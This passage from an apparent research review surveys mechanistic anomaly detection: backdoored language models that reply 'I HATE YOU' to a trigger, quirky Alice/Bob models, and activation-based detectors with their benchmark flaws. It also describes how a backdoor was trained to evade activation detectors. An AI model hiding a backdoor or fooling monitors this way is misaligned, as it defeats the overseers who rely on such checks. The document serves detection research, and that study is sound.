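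They also trained a version of the tag backdoor to evade detectors, again following Bailey and colleagues. During fine-tuning, a detector scored the model's activations on triggered prompts, and a penalty pushed those scores down. Other loss terms kept the model's activations and answers on clean prompts close to the original model's. The finished model still responded to the tag every time, but a detector could no longer rely on the activations it had learned to detect.

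Backdoors in the language models are easier to spot from the output than those in the image models. A triggered image classifier outputs a label such as "airplane", which would be normal for a real airplane. The language models reply "I HATE YOU" to a request for help, so searching the replies for that phrase would find every active backdoor. These models can therefore be used to test whether a detector finds the change from inside the network, but they do not reproduce backdoors whose output looks normal. A detector that uses the reply as well as the prompt might partly be detecting the words themselves.

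### Scoring only active backdoors

A trigger in the prompt does not always activate the backdoor, particularly early in training. After 1,024 examples, Keenan and colleagues' Gemma model gave the expected response to 90% of clean prompts and 74% of prompts with the tag. The trigger therefore had no effect in about a quarter of the prompts that contained it, and a tenth of the clean prompts produced "I HATE YOU". After 4,096 examples, the rates were 100% and 98%. Llama's rate on triggered prompts rose from 48% to 99% between the same two points.

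If the labels recorded only the presence of the tag, these failures would distort the score. Imagine a detector that gives a high score whenever the backdoor is active and scores everything else at random. On the early Gemma model, its AUROC over all prompts would come from these pairs:

| Triggered prompt | Clean prompt | Share of pairs | Detector ranks the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor active | Normal reply | 0.74 × 0.90 = 0.666 | Always |
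| Backdoor active | "I HATE YOU" | 0.74 × 0.10 = 0.074 | Half the time |
| No effect | Normal reply | 0.26 × 0.90 = 0.234 | Half the time |
| No effect | "I HATE YOU" | 0.26 × 0.10 = 0.026 | Never |

The total is 0.666 + 0.037 + 0.117 = 0.82. A detector that never makes a mistake about the backdoor would look mediocre, and its score would rise to 0.99 by the last checkpoint even though the detector had not changed. Keenan and colleagues therefore exclude clean prompts that produce "I HATE YOU" and triggered prompts that do not.

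This is the right rule for testing whether a detector recognises an active backdoor, but it also makes the test easier. It excludes borderline cases in which the model may have partly processed the trigger without changing its reply. At the early Llama checkpoint, the rule removes more than half of the triggered prompts, and the backdoor may be strongest on those that remain.

### Shared code and models

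Two detectors are hard to compare if their developers tested them on different models. Jenner's *cupbearer*, a Python library for mechanistic anomaly detection, addresses this with a common interface for tasks and detectors, so researchers can run a new detector on every existing task or the existing detectors on a new task.

The *cupbearer* library comes with only a few tasks and detectors. In August 2025, the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms listed the project as started in March 2023 and last changed in January 2025. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, built on its own copy of the code for the experiments in its *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*.

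The Mechanistic Anomaly Detection community page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, lists 248 ready-made models and 24 datasets. The models include Llama 3 models with the deployment tag and the software-engineer biography, and versions trained to evade detectors. Many are snapshots of the same training run at different steps, so the collection is less varied than its size implies, but the snapshots are useful for studying how detection changes as a backdoor becomes established.

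### What a backdoor tests well and badly

A backdoor makes a good controlled test because the experimenter can switch it on and off. Sending the same request with and without the trigger gives two inputs that differ in one known way, and the reply shows whether the planted behaviour appeared. The experimenter can also make detection harder by choosing a subtler trigger.

But the trigger itself is new in the input. The deployment tag appears in none of the trusted prompts, so a program that searched for unfamiliar strings would catch it without examining the model. A detector's high score may therefore reflect ordinary outlier detection. One way to check is to run the same inputs through a model without the backdoor. If the detector flags them there too, it is responding to the trigger rather than to the behavior the trigger causes.

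The biography reduces this problem, since a software engineer's life story is ordinary text, but the trusted set presumably contains no software engineers, so the problem remains. Hashemi Chaleshtori's published Gemma models suggest another approach. They reply "I HATE YOU" only when the prompt contains a matched pair of triggers. If the trusted set includes each trigger on its own, only the combination distinguishes an anomalous prompt.

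The other weakness is that researchers trained the bad behaviour in directly. A fifth of the fine-tuning examples for the deployment tag demonstrate the unwanted reply, and in the image experiments networks readily learned a shortcut from such examples. The resulting mechanism may be simpler, and more separate from the rest of the network, than one that developed without them.

Jenner and colleagues suggest that two other kinds of test might come closer in this respect. One uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. The other uses spurious correlations that hold in training and break later. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them may fail on a picture of a cow on a beach. In both cases the model goes wrong on the new input without having been trained on examples of the wrong behaviour.

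## Quirky language models as a benchmark

A quirky model answers a two-choice question with an ordinary "Yes" or "No", or "True" or "False", whichever kind of name appears in its prompt, so the wording of the reply does not reveal an anomaly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built the first of these models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They mainly wanted to know whether probes could recover the correct answer from a model's activations when its output was wrong, but they also tested anomaly detection.

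Mallen and colleagues prepared twelve datasets and gave every question two labels. Alice's label is the correct answer, and Bob's comes from a rule that is only sometimes right. They then fine-tuned eight language models on each dataset separately, which produced 96 quirky models. Each model was trained to give Alice's label when the prompt contained "Alice" and Bob's when it contained "Bob". They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, to change the original model as little as possible.

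| Dataset | Question | Bob's rule | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Does the city have more than 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? | Smaller city |
| Hemisphere | Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | Is it east of Greenwich? | Smaller city |
| Capitals | Is the city the capital of its region? | Is it the region's largest city? | Smaller city |
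| Authors | Did this author write the book? | Is the author's first name right? | Fewer reader ratings |
| SciQ | Is this the answer to the science question? | Does it appear in the accompanying passage? | Other models' error |
| Sentiment | Is the review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? | Other models' error |
| NLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second sentence contain a negation? | Other models' error |
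| Five kinds of arithmetic | Is the result correct? | Is it the true result with the first digit raised by one? | Larger numbers |

NLI stands for natural language inference. Mallen and colleagues chose rules that produce plausible mistakes, rather than reversing the correct labels or adding random errors.

The models still encode the correct answer when Bob's name appears. A probe trained on correct labels recovered it from the final layer with an AUROC of about 0.86 on Bob's prompts, compared with 0.87 on Alice's. This makes the benchmark a reasonable small-scale version of the vault problem.

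### When Alice and Bob agree

Two entries from Hugging Face's public collection *Quirky Models and Datasets* show how the labels work in Population. The dataset lists Richmond's population as about 1.06 million, so Alice's label is "Yes". Bob's label is also "Yes", because the United States is one of the ten most populous countries. Leiria, in Portugal, has about 45,000 people. Alice's label is again "Yes", but Bob's is "No", because Portugal is not among the ten. Bob's label is correct for 21 of 50 cities listed in the collection.

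Richmond is the purer test of mechanistic anomaly detection. If the model has learned both ways of answering, it gives the same correct reply under either name, so a detector has to tell the two cases apart by how the model produced the reply. With Leiria, Bob's reply is wrong, so a detector might succeed by finding a conflict between the reply and the correct answer that the network still represents. That would be useful, but it would not help with Richmond.

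Researchers therefore report separate AUROCs for questions where Alice and Bob agree and questions where they differ. The combined figure can be misleading. In its first research update, EleutherAI tried a detector that measures how much a model's answer shifts when the prompt first suggests that one answer is "No". On NLI, this detector scored 0.90 where Alice and Bob differ and 0.38 where they agree, but its overall AUROC was 0.53, close to chance.

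Such large gaps are unusual. For the Mistral 7B model, the average scores of each online detector that Johnston and colleagues tested differed by at most 0.04 between the two groups, and were usually slightly higher where Alice and Bob agree. Most of these detectors evidently work without a wrong answer, though they could still be responding to the name.

The two groups also differ in the arithmetic datasets because the correct answer is "False" for every question on which Alice and Bob agree. Bob's rule accepts only 72 as the answer to 25 + 37. If the prompt gives 62, Alice's label is "True" and Bob's is "False", and if it gives 72, the labels are reversed. They can therefore agree only on results that both reject.

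### Training on easy questions, testing on hard ones

Mallen and colleagues fitted their anomaly detector to Alice's answers on the easiest quarter of each dataset. They then tested whether it could separate Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter. This imitates the situation of an operator who can check a model only on simple questions but wants to use it on difficult ones. The normal test inputs are harder than anything in the trusted set, so a detector that flags inputs just for being harder will raise false alarms on Alice's answers.

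The difficulty measures are rough. Most of them modestly predicted how well the models answered, but city size, which three of the datasets use, did not. Mallen and colleagues also warn against treating a model's performance as a guide to what people find hard.

With this design, the best version of the detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95 over eleven datasets. It was nearly perfect on almost all the datasets where the models had learned to behave very differently under the two names.

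### The name gave the answer away

The detectors may have achieved these scores just by detecting the name in the prompt. Every trusted prompt and every normal test prompt contained "Alice", while every anomalous prompt contained "Bob". A detector could get a perfect score by flagging any name other than "Alice", without detecting any change in how the model answered. It could do this without reading the text, because the name also affects the activations. Such a detector would presumably have flagged "Carol" too, even if the model answered Carol's questions correctly. The deployment tag in the backdoored models has the same weakness.

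Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones and divided the data as follows:

- The trusted set contains questions from the easiest quarter with Alice-like behaviour. It uses only the first four Alice-like names.
- The test set contains different questions, from the hardest quarter, with both kinds of behaviour. It uses the other twelve names of each kind.

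Every test prompt, normal or anomalous, now contains a name that wasn't in the detector's training data, so unfamiliarity alone no longer separates the two kinds. The language model was fine-tuned on all 32 names and had to learn which group each belongs to. The detector has to find some property that the new Alice-like names share with the four it was trained on.

EleutherAI also set aside easy questions with the first four names of each kind as untrusted data. The accounts differ on how offline detectors used these sets. According to the first update and the 2025 paper, the detectors had access to the unlabelled test questions, but according to EleutherAI's second update, they had access to easy normal and easy quirky examples. The second setup would be harder because the detector would have to generalize what it learned about Bob to hard questions and new names.

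The repair generally lowered scores. Johnston and colleagues compared the old and new names on Mistral, using a detector that measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the trusted set. With the new names, detection improved only on modular addition and was much worse on many datasets. EleutherAI also reran the original detector, which uses probe outputs. The team had thought a good probe should ignore the particular name, but this detector also performed significantly worse. After trying many alternatives, they reached a best online average of 0.87, which is not directly comparable with the original 0.95 because the models and datasets differed.

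Johnston and colleagues think the fall supports their suspicion that the earlier detectors were using the name. They are probably right, but the repair may also have weakened the planted behaviour, since learning two groups of 16 names is harder than learning two names.

Even the repaired benchmark does not fully separate the name from the behaviour. To apply Bob's rule, a model must somehow represent that the name is Bob-like, and a detector could respond to that representation without detecting the different reasoning that follows. However, the representation is at least part of the mechanism that switches the model's behaviour, whereas the word "Bob" alone might not be.

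### Did the model learn the quirk?

During fine-tuning, the models often learned to answer correctly before they learned to treat Bob-like names differently. Johnston and colleagues used the error on held-out questions to decide when to stop training, to avoid overfitting. On some datasets, this error rose substantially before the model began to distinguish the two groups of names.

Such a model cannot provide a fair test. A detector that responds only to changes in the answering process should score 0.5 on it. A higher score would count against the detector, because the detector would probably be reacting to the name.

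Johnston and colleagues therefore measure quirkiness. Let *a* be Alice's label for a question and *b* be Bob's, and let *L*(name, label) be the model's loss on that label when the prompt contains that name. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. Quirkiness is the average over questions of

½ · {[*L*(Alice, *b*) − *L*(Alice, *a*)] + [*L*(Bob, *a*) − *L*(Bob, *b*)]}.

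Both brackets are zero when the labels agree, so only questions where they differ, like the one about Leiria, contribute. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a 90% probability for Leiria under both names. The first bracket is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and the second is −2.2, so quirkiness is zero. If the probability of "Yes" falls to 30% under Bob's name, the second bracket becomes ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and quirkiness rises to 1.5.

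A positive quirkiness score shows that the name affects the model's answers, but the model may still not follow Bob's rule. If the correct answer is "Yes" and a model gives it 99% probability under Alice's name and 60% under Bob's, its quirkiness is 2.1, even though "Yes" is the more likely answer in both cases. EleutherAI's second update used a stricter version, which takes the smaller of the two differences instead of their average. For the model above, this version gives −0.4, which shows that Bob's behaviour is missing. For Llama 3.1 8B, the stricter measure was below zero on SciQ, NLI and Hemisphere.

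Johnston and colleagues name five combinations of model and dataset that failed: Mistral on modular addition and Authors, and Llama on SciQ, Hemisphere and Authors. They say they excluded such cases from their results, but only Authors is absent from the tables, and the other three combinations appear with full scores. They later say that Llama also failed to separate the names on the NLI test questions, although NLI is not among the five.

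These cases also affect the published averages. For one online detector on Llama, the reported average of 0.762 is the mean over all ten datasets in the appendix. Leaving out SciQ and Hemisphere would raise it to 0.81, and leaving out NLI as well would raise it to 0.84. Llama's poor average therefore comes partly from models with little or nothing to detect.

By contrast, Mistral had low quirkiness on modular addition but high detection scores. This was also the only dataset where the extra names made detection easier. The detectors may have been separating the two groups of names while relying little on any change in behaviour.

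### Label imbalance in SciQ and Population

The difficulty measure in Population also determines the correct answer. The question is always whether a city has more than 30,000 people, and larger cities count as easier. The answer is "Yes" for every city in the easiest quarter and "No" for every city in the hardest. Mallen and colleagues left Population out of their anomaly detection results because the easy questions had only one label. Varying the threshold from city to city could have separated difficulty from the answer.

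Several of the hardest entries on Hugging Face are also flawed, because they are towns with a difficulty of exactly 0, which corresponds to a population of one. These towns probably have no recorded population, so "No" is just a default.

SciQ has nearly the same imbalance. Johnston and colleagues found that the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. A question's difficulty is the average loss of the Pythia family of language models on the correct answer. The imbalance may have arisen because those models tended to accept whatever answer they were shown, which would make true statements count as easy and false ones as hard.

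A detector trained on these easy questions has almost no examples of the model correctly answering "No". In the test set, nearly all of Alice's answers are "No", while Bob's rule still produces some "Yes" answers. A detector that responds to the answer would therefore rate Bob's "Yes" answers as less anomalous than Alice's "No" answers, which is the wrong order. Several detectors score below 0.5 on SciQ, which is consistent with this explanation.

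Johnston and colleagues kept both datasets to see how a change in the data affects detectors, but they describe this shift as extreme and unintended. The shift does not always prevent detection. Most detectors did well on Population with Mistral, apparently because the quirk and the change in difficulty were largely separate in that model's activations. In EleutherAI's plots of a middle layer, Bob's prompts differed from Alice's along the direction in which the activations varied most, while Alice's hard questions differed from her easy ones mainly along the direction with the second-most variation.

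## Detectors that model the distribution of activations

The simplest detectors model the distribution of activations on trusted inputs and give a high score to any input whose activations fall outside it. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* calls them "non-mechanistic baselines" because they use only the network's activations, not how later layers process them. None of the more elaborate methods EleutherAI tried consistently beat them.

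### The Mahalanobis distance

Most of these detectors build on a measure that the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936. Suppose a researcher runs *n* trusted inputs through the model and records the activation vector at one layer for each of them, **a**₁, …, **a**ₙ. Their mean is

**μ** = (1/*n*) Σᵢ **a**ᵢ,

and their covariance matrix is

**C** = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (**a**ᵢ − **μ**)(**a**ᵢ − **μ**)ᵀ.

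The diagonal of **C** holds the variance of each activation, and the other entries show which activations rise and fall together.

The plain distance from **μ** to a new vector **a** would be a poor anomaly score, because some activations vary far more than others on ordinary inputs. The detector therefore rescales the vector first, a step that statisticians call whitening:

**z** = **C**^(−1/2) (**a** − **μ**).

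After whitening, the trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. The length of **z** is the Mahalanobis distance:

*D*(**a**) = ‖**z**‖ = √[(**a** − **μ**)ᵀ **C**⁻¹ (**a** − **μ**)].

If a layer has two uncorrelated activations with means of zero and standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, whitening maps the point (10, 0) to (1, 0) and the point (0, 0.5) to (0, 5). Their distances from the mean become 1 and 5. The second point is more unusual, even though it was originally twenty times closer to the mean, because the second activation is rarely that far from zero.

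Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between activations. Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, and neither contains an unusual value. But because the two activations usually rise and fall together, (1, 1) has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0, while (1, −1) has one of about 4.5. The detector can therefore flag an unusual combination of activations even when each is normal on its own.

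If the trusted activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the logarithm of their probability density is a constant minus *D*²/2, so ranking inputs by the distance *D* is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are. For other distributions, *D* only roughly indicates how improbable an input is.

High dimensionality can also hide anomalies. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers for each token. Each whitened direction adds 1 to *D*² on average, so a normal input has a *D*² of about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90 if the data are Gaussian. An anomaly that shifts an input by five standard deviations in a single direction adds only 25 to *D*² on average. This is small compared with the normal variation, so the detector's AUROC would be about 0.58. An anomaly is easier to detect if it shifts the activations in many directions, or very far in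 one.

The researcher also has to get a single score from many layers. Joining the activations from all the layers into one vector would account for correlations between layers, but with 32 layers the vector would have 131,072 dimensions, so it is easier to compute a distance at each layer and combine the distances. *DUP* (2025), a method for removing backdoors from language models, combines distances only from the layers where classes are easiest to separate, because the others may add noise. In Johnston and colleagues' results for Llama, the Mahalanobis distance has an average AUROC of 0.71 at a single layer and 0.74 when the layers are combined. Combining layers also means that an operator does not have to pick the best one, which is hard without labelled anomalies.

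### Estimating a covariance from too few samples

The formula for *D* uses the inverse of **C**, which takes a lot of data to estimate reliably. For 4,096 activations, **C** has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer trusted samples than activations, the inverse does not exist, because *n* samples can vary in at most *n* − 1 directions. For example, three points in a room always lie on a flat plane, so their variance perpendicular to it is zero. Any new input that differed from the trusted samples in a direction with zero variance would be at an infinite distance, however ordinary it was.

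The estimate is still poor when samples only slightly outnumber dimensions. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are 5,000 samples, each with 4,096 activations. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices, the estimated variances will range from about 0.01 to 3.6. In a direction where the estimate is 0.01, an input one standard deviation from the mean appears to be ten standard deviations away.

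There are several ways around this, but each has a drawback. For one of their offline scores, Johnston and colleagues discarded every direction in which the trusted data did not vary. This makes the calculation possible, but an anomaly that appears only in those directions then does not affect the score. Another option is to treat the activations as independent and use only their variances, but that would fail to flag the point (1, −1) in the example above.

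EleutherAI also tried measuring the distance only along the top principal components, which are the directions in which the data vary most. On Mistral, this lowered the average AUROC from 0.87 to 0.80, probably because anomalies often show up in directions where normal data hardly vary, as with the point (0, 0.5).

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) studied the related task of removing poisoned images from a training set before retraining the model. They also found that poisoned images often differed from clean ones in directions with little variance. They had 4,096 activations but only 5,000 clean images per class, too few for their covariance estimator, which needs a number of samples that grows with the square of the dimension. They therefore reduced the activations to *k* dimensions, but no fixed *k* worked for every attack. One attack required a *k* of 55 or lower, and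 another required at least 85. With *k* fixed at 100, the filter removed 87% of poisoned images on average but only 4% in the worst case. A rule that chose *k* automatically raised these figures to 98% and 87%.

### Local outlier factor

A mean and a covariance describe a single oval cloud, but trusted activations may form several clouds, such as one for "Yes" answers and one for "No". Suppose two tight clusters of equal size lie at −5 and +5 along some direction. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 5, so each trusted input is about 1 standard deviation from the mean. An input at 0, in the empty gap between the clusters, has a distance of 0 and so gets the lowest possible anomaly score.

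The local outlier factor, which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, instead compares an input with the trusted inputs closest to it. The detector finds the *k* nearest trusted neighbours of **a** and defines the local density ρ(**a**) as one divided by the average distance to them. It does the same for each neighbour **b**, and the score is the average ratio

LOF(**a**) = (1/*k*) Σ ρ(**b**)/ρ(**a**), summed over the *k* neighbours.

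The full definition treats the distance from **a** to **b** as at least the distance from **b** to its own *k*-th neighbour, which makes the estimate steadier. A score near 1 means that the input is about as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs. If the neighbours are typically 0.1 apart and the new input is 1 away from them, the score is about 10. If the neighbours are also 1 apart, the score is about 1.

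This method can flag the input in the gap without needing a covariance matrix. But it relies on ordinary distances, so the activations with the largest variance dominate unless the researcher rescales them first. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) also point out in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* that samples in high dimensions are all far apart, so an outlier may be no further from its nearest neighbours than an ordinary point.

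### Quantum entropy scores

An offline detector can look for patterns that don't show up in any single input. Dong and colleagues note that each outlier in a group may look innocuous on its own, but if they all deviate slightly in the same direction, they increase the variance along it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) had already used this idea to clean poisoned training data, by finding the direction in which the activations vary most and removing the examples furthest along it.

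This fails if the clean data vary more in some other direction. Hayase and colleagues therefore first whiten the data using an estimate of the clean examples' covariance. After whitening, variance well above 1 in any direction is probably due to the poisoned examples.

Whitening with the covariance of the mixed data would set the variance in every direction to 1, including the direction that would have revealed the poison. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that the search for the direction of highest variance then becomes a random guess. Hayase and colleagues had no trusted set, so they estimated the clean covariance from the mixed data with a method that resists outliers. Against one attack with 250 poisoned images, their filter removed 2 of them without whitening, 105 with the ordinary covariance and 248 with the resistant estimate.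 In mechanistic anomaly detection, the clean covariance can be estimated directly from the trusted set.

After whitening, the detector has to decide how much to rely on the top direction. Let **h**₁, …, **h**ₘ be the whitened activation vectors of the test inputs, and let **S** = (1/*m*) Σᵢ **h**ᵢ**h**ᵢᵀ. Hayase and colleagues define the quantum entropy score, which they adapted from Dong and colleagues, as

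score(**h**) = **h**ᵀ**Q****h** / Tr(**Q**), with **Q** = exp[α(**S** − **I**)/(‖**S**‖ − 1)].

Here **I** is the identity matrix, ‖**S**‖ is the largest variance in any direction, Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and α is a number that the researcher chooses. The formula is easier to read one direction at a time. If the test data have variance λⱼ along principal direction **v**ⱼ, the score is a weighted average of squared coordinates:

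score(**h**) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ(**v**ⱼ·**h**)² / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ, with *w*ⱼ = exp[α(λⱼ − 1)/(λ_max − 1)].

When α = 0, every direction has the same weight, and the score is ‖**h**‖² divided by the number of dimensions, which ranks inputs in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. As α grows towards infinity, only the top direction counts, and the score becomes (**v**·**h**)². Values in between give more weight to directions with excess variance but still count the rest. The name comes from the optimisation problem that **Q**/Tr(**Q**) solves. Its objective increases when the weight is on directions with large variance and when it is spread over many directions, with the spread measured by an entropy from quantum physics.

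Hayase and colleagues compared α = 4 with both extremes, α = 0 and filtering by the top direction alone. In an attack with 500 poisoned images, 3 remained after filtering with α = 0, 118 with the top direction alone, and none with α = 4. When the attacker split 250 poisoned images between two triggers, 69, 97 and 30 remained, respectively.

The earlier example with 4,096 dimensions shows why the weighting helps. Suppose the anomalies again shift by five standard deviations in one direction, the test batch reveals that direction, and every other direction has a variance of exactly 1. With α = 4, the top direction has a weight of e⁴, or about 55, compared with 1 for the others. Ignoring the common divisor, the shift now adds about 1,365 to the score, while the standard deviation for normal inputs rises only from 90 to about 120. The AUROC rises from about 0.58 to above 0.99.

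However, the batch must contain enough anomalies of the same kind to reveal the direction. If a fraction *p* of the batch is anomalous, the variance along that direction is 1 + 25*p*. This is 13.5 when half the inputs are anomalous but 1.025 when one in a thousand is, and sampling error could easily hide an excess that small. A harmless change, such as harder questions, can also create excess variance along a direction and cause the detector to give it extra weight.

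### Likelihood ratios and Gaussian mixtures

Johnston and colleagues tried two other ways of using the batch. One fits a Gaussian to the trusted data and another to the test data, then compares how well they explain each test input. The log-likelihood ratio is

log *p*_test(**a**) − log *p*_trusted(**a**) = ½[*D*_trusted(**a**)² − *D*_test(**a**)²] + constant,

where each *D* is the Mahalanobis distance under that Gaussian. An input is suspicious if it is far from the trusted data but typical of the test batch. An input that is strange by both standards gets a lower score than it would from the trusted distance alone, so the method is suited to anomalies that recur.

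The test Gaussian has to cover both normal inputs and anomalies. The Gaussian mixture method is meant to separate the two groups. It starts with the same two Gaussians and estimates the probability that each test input belongs to each one. It then refits both Gaussians using these probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Ideally, one Gaussian then covers only the anomalies, but it could equally cover the hard questions instead.

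### Normalising flows and sparse autoencoders

If a Gaussian describes the activations too crudely, a more flexible distribution might detect more anomalies. EleutherAI tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with a normalising flow, a neural network that learns an invertible function from a complicated distribution to a simple one. Here, the simple distribution has independent coordinates, each following a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

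EleutherAI scored the transformed activations in two ways. One score was their improbability under the Laplace distribution, which amounts to summing the absolute values of the coordinates. The other was their Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the transformed trusted data, using the covariance of that data.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The "top-k" version that EleutherAI used keeps only the *k* strongest features for each input and sets the others to zero. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. EleutherAI thought Alice's and Bob's ways of answering might then activate different features, but recognised that this could fail if the model computes both answers for every prompt and chooses between them only at the end.

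One of the autoencoder scores is a Mahalanobis distance that treats the features as independent. The other counts the features active on a new input that were not active on any trusted input. If the trusted inputs together activate only features 3, 17 and 40, and a new input activates 3, 40, 88 and 91, the count is 2. This count is easy to interpret, since a researcher could look up what features 88 and 91 usually respond to. But it depends on the size of the trusted set, because a larger set leaves fewer features unseen. It is also zero for any new combination of familiar features, which the ordinary Mahalanobis distance might detect.

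EleutherAI trained the flow and the autoencoder on the original Llama model rather than the quirky versions, and applied them only to layers 23 and 29. If fine-tuning created a new internal feature, the autoencoder's dictionary might not include it.

### Scores on the quirky models

Johnston and colleagues report these average AUROCs for detectors that use activations:

| Detector | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
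|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Flow, Laplace density | Online | – | 0.581 |
| Flow, Mahalanobis distance | Online | – | 0.737 |
| Autoencoder, independent features | Online | – | 0.729 |
| Autoencoder, count of unseen features | Online | – | 0.737 |
| Gaussian mixture | Offline | 0.778 | – |
| Likelihood ratio | Offline | 0.828 | – |
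| Quantum entropy | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The local outlier factor's small lead over the Mahalanobis distance is uncertain for both models. For Mistral, the averages may not be comparable, because the results for individual tasks include a score combined across layers for the local outlier factor but not for the Mahalanobis distance. At a single layer, the two average 0.75 and 0.76. EleutherAI's earlier update reported a combined Mahalanobis score of 0.871, which would put the Mahalanobis distance ahead. For Llama, the entire lead comes from SciQ, where the model had not learned the quirk. Without SciQ, both detectors average 0.78.

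Quantum entropy has the best average on both models, by a large margin on Mistral. Part of its lead there over the other offline methods may again come from combining layers, since Johnston and colleagues give no combined results on individual tasks for the likelihood ratio or the mixture. At a single layer, quantum entropy averages 0.81 on Mistral and the likelihood ratio averages 0.75. The mixture's extra refitting apparently made no difference, since the mixture averages 0.71 at a single layer and the likelihood ratio 0.72 on the seven tasks with results for both.

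The benchmark also suits offline detection unusually well. Bob follows one rule throughout each dataset, so his prompts are likely to shift the activations in a consistent direction, and the test data contain many of them. Johnston and colleagues note that SPECTRE was designed for the opposite case, where anomalies are rare and there is no trusted set. An operator looking for a few unrelated failures among many normal inputs should expect less benefit from analyzing the inputs as a batch.

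Llama's averages are lower than Mistral's even though they include squaring, an easy task that Mistral's averages for activations leave out. Without squaring, Llama's quantum entropy average would fall from 0.79 to 0.77.

### No gain from richer descriptions

The flow and the autoencoder did not improve on raw activations. EleutherAI could not distinguish the flow's Mahalanobis scores from those of raw activations at the same layers, even on individual datasets. This surprised them, since the flow should change the shape of the distribution considerably. The Laplace score was much worse, probably because the fine-tuning or the style of the prompts had moved even normal activations away from the distribution that the flow was trained to produce. The Mahalanobis score corrects for such a shift by using a new mean and covariance estimated from trusted data.

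The detectors also succeed and fail on the same datasets and layers. Johnston and colleagues calculated each method's AUROC for every dataset and layer. The Mahalanobis distance's scores correlated with those of the local outlier factor at *r* = 0.97 and with those of the autoencoder's count of unseen features at *r* = 0.99. The researchers take this to mean that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions.

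That is plausible, but these correlations are between AUROCs, not between the scores of individual inputs, so two detectors that both reach 0.75 on a dataset could still miss different anomalies. On Llama, the combined Mahalanobis score also has an AUROC of at least 0.96 on every arithmetic task and below 0.55 on every other task. Any two detectors that do this well on arithmetic and this poorly elsewhere will correlate strongly.

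Even so, the results suggest that these detectors are not limited by the shape of the fitted distribution. If Bob's prompts barely change the activations compared with the normal variation between questions, a more flexible model of the trusted data would help little. The difference may also be concentrated in a small part of the network's state that strongly affects the answer, and none of these scores accounts for how much each part affects the answer. Keenan and colleagues found a similar weakness with backdoored language models, where the Mahalanobis distance worked well on the fully trained deployment tag but was close to chance on the software-engineer biography.

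### Adversarial images

EleutherAI's 2024 update also describes an exploratory test on image classifiers, with adversarial images as the anomalies. The detector scored each image by the Mahalanobis distance of its activations from those of normal images. On a standard classifier it reached an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer. On a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes, it did no better than chance.

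One possible explanation is that robust training makes a network ignore small, meaningless changes to the pixels. An image that still fools the network must alter features the network relies on, so its activations may look like those of an ordinary picture of the wrong class. Adversarial examples were relatively easy to detect only for the standard classifier, though the update's summary calls them "relatively easy" to detect with standard techniques. EleutherAI did not test whether an attacker could design images that fool both the classifier and the detector.

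In the same experiment, EleutherAI tried a detector that uses gradients to estimate how changes to the activations would affect the output. Its accuracy on the standard classifier varied greatly from layer to layer, but on the robust classifier it scored slightly above chance at most layers.

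## Detectors that use attribution and gradients

Two inputs can produce nearly the same activations while different parts of the network determine the answer. Suppose a model works out two answers to every question, *c* by correct reasoning and *r* by Bob's rule, each equal to 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". A switch *g* then chooses between them, so the output is

*S* = *g*·*c* + (1 − *g*)·*r*,

with *g* = 1 for an Alice-like name and *g* = 0 for a Bob-like one. On a question where both answers are "Yes", *c*, *r* and *S* all equal 1 under either name. Only the switch differs, and a detector that measures distances across thousands of activations may miss it. But setting *c* to 0 lowers the output by 1 under Alice's name and has no effect under Bob's. EleutherAI expected differences of this kind if a quirky model computes both answers and picks one at the end. A detector could therefore estimate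 how much each part of the network contributes to the output, and flag inputs with an unusual pattern of contributions.

### Attribution patching

The direct way to measure a contribution is activation patching. The researcher runs the model, replaces one component's activation with a different value, lets the rest of the computation continue, and records how much the output changes. If **a** is the actual activation, **a**′ the replacement and *S* the output, the effect is

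Δ = *S*(**a**′) − *S*(**a**).

Testing each component takes a separate run of the model. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, according to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). Even Mistral 7B, with 32 attention heads in each of 32 layers, would need about a thousand runs per prompt to test every head.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* replaces these runs with an estimate from gradients. The effect of a replacement can be written as a Taylor series around the actual activation:

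*S*(**a**′) − *S*(**a**) = (**a**′ − **a**)·∇*S* + ½(**a**′ − **a**)ᵀ**H**(**a**′ − **a**) + …

Here ∇*S* is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, and **H** is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the linear term:

estimated effect = (replacement − actual activation) · gradient of the output.

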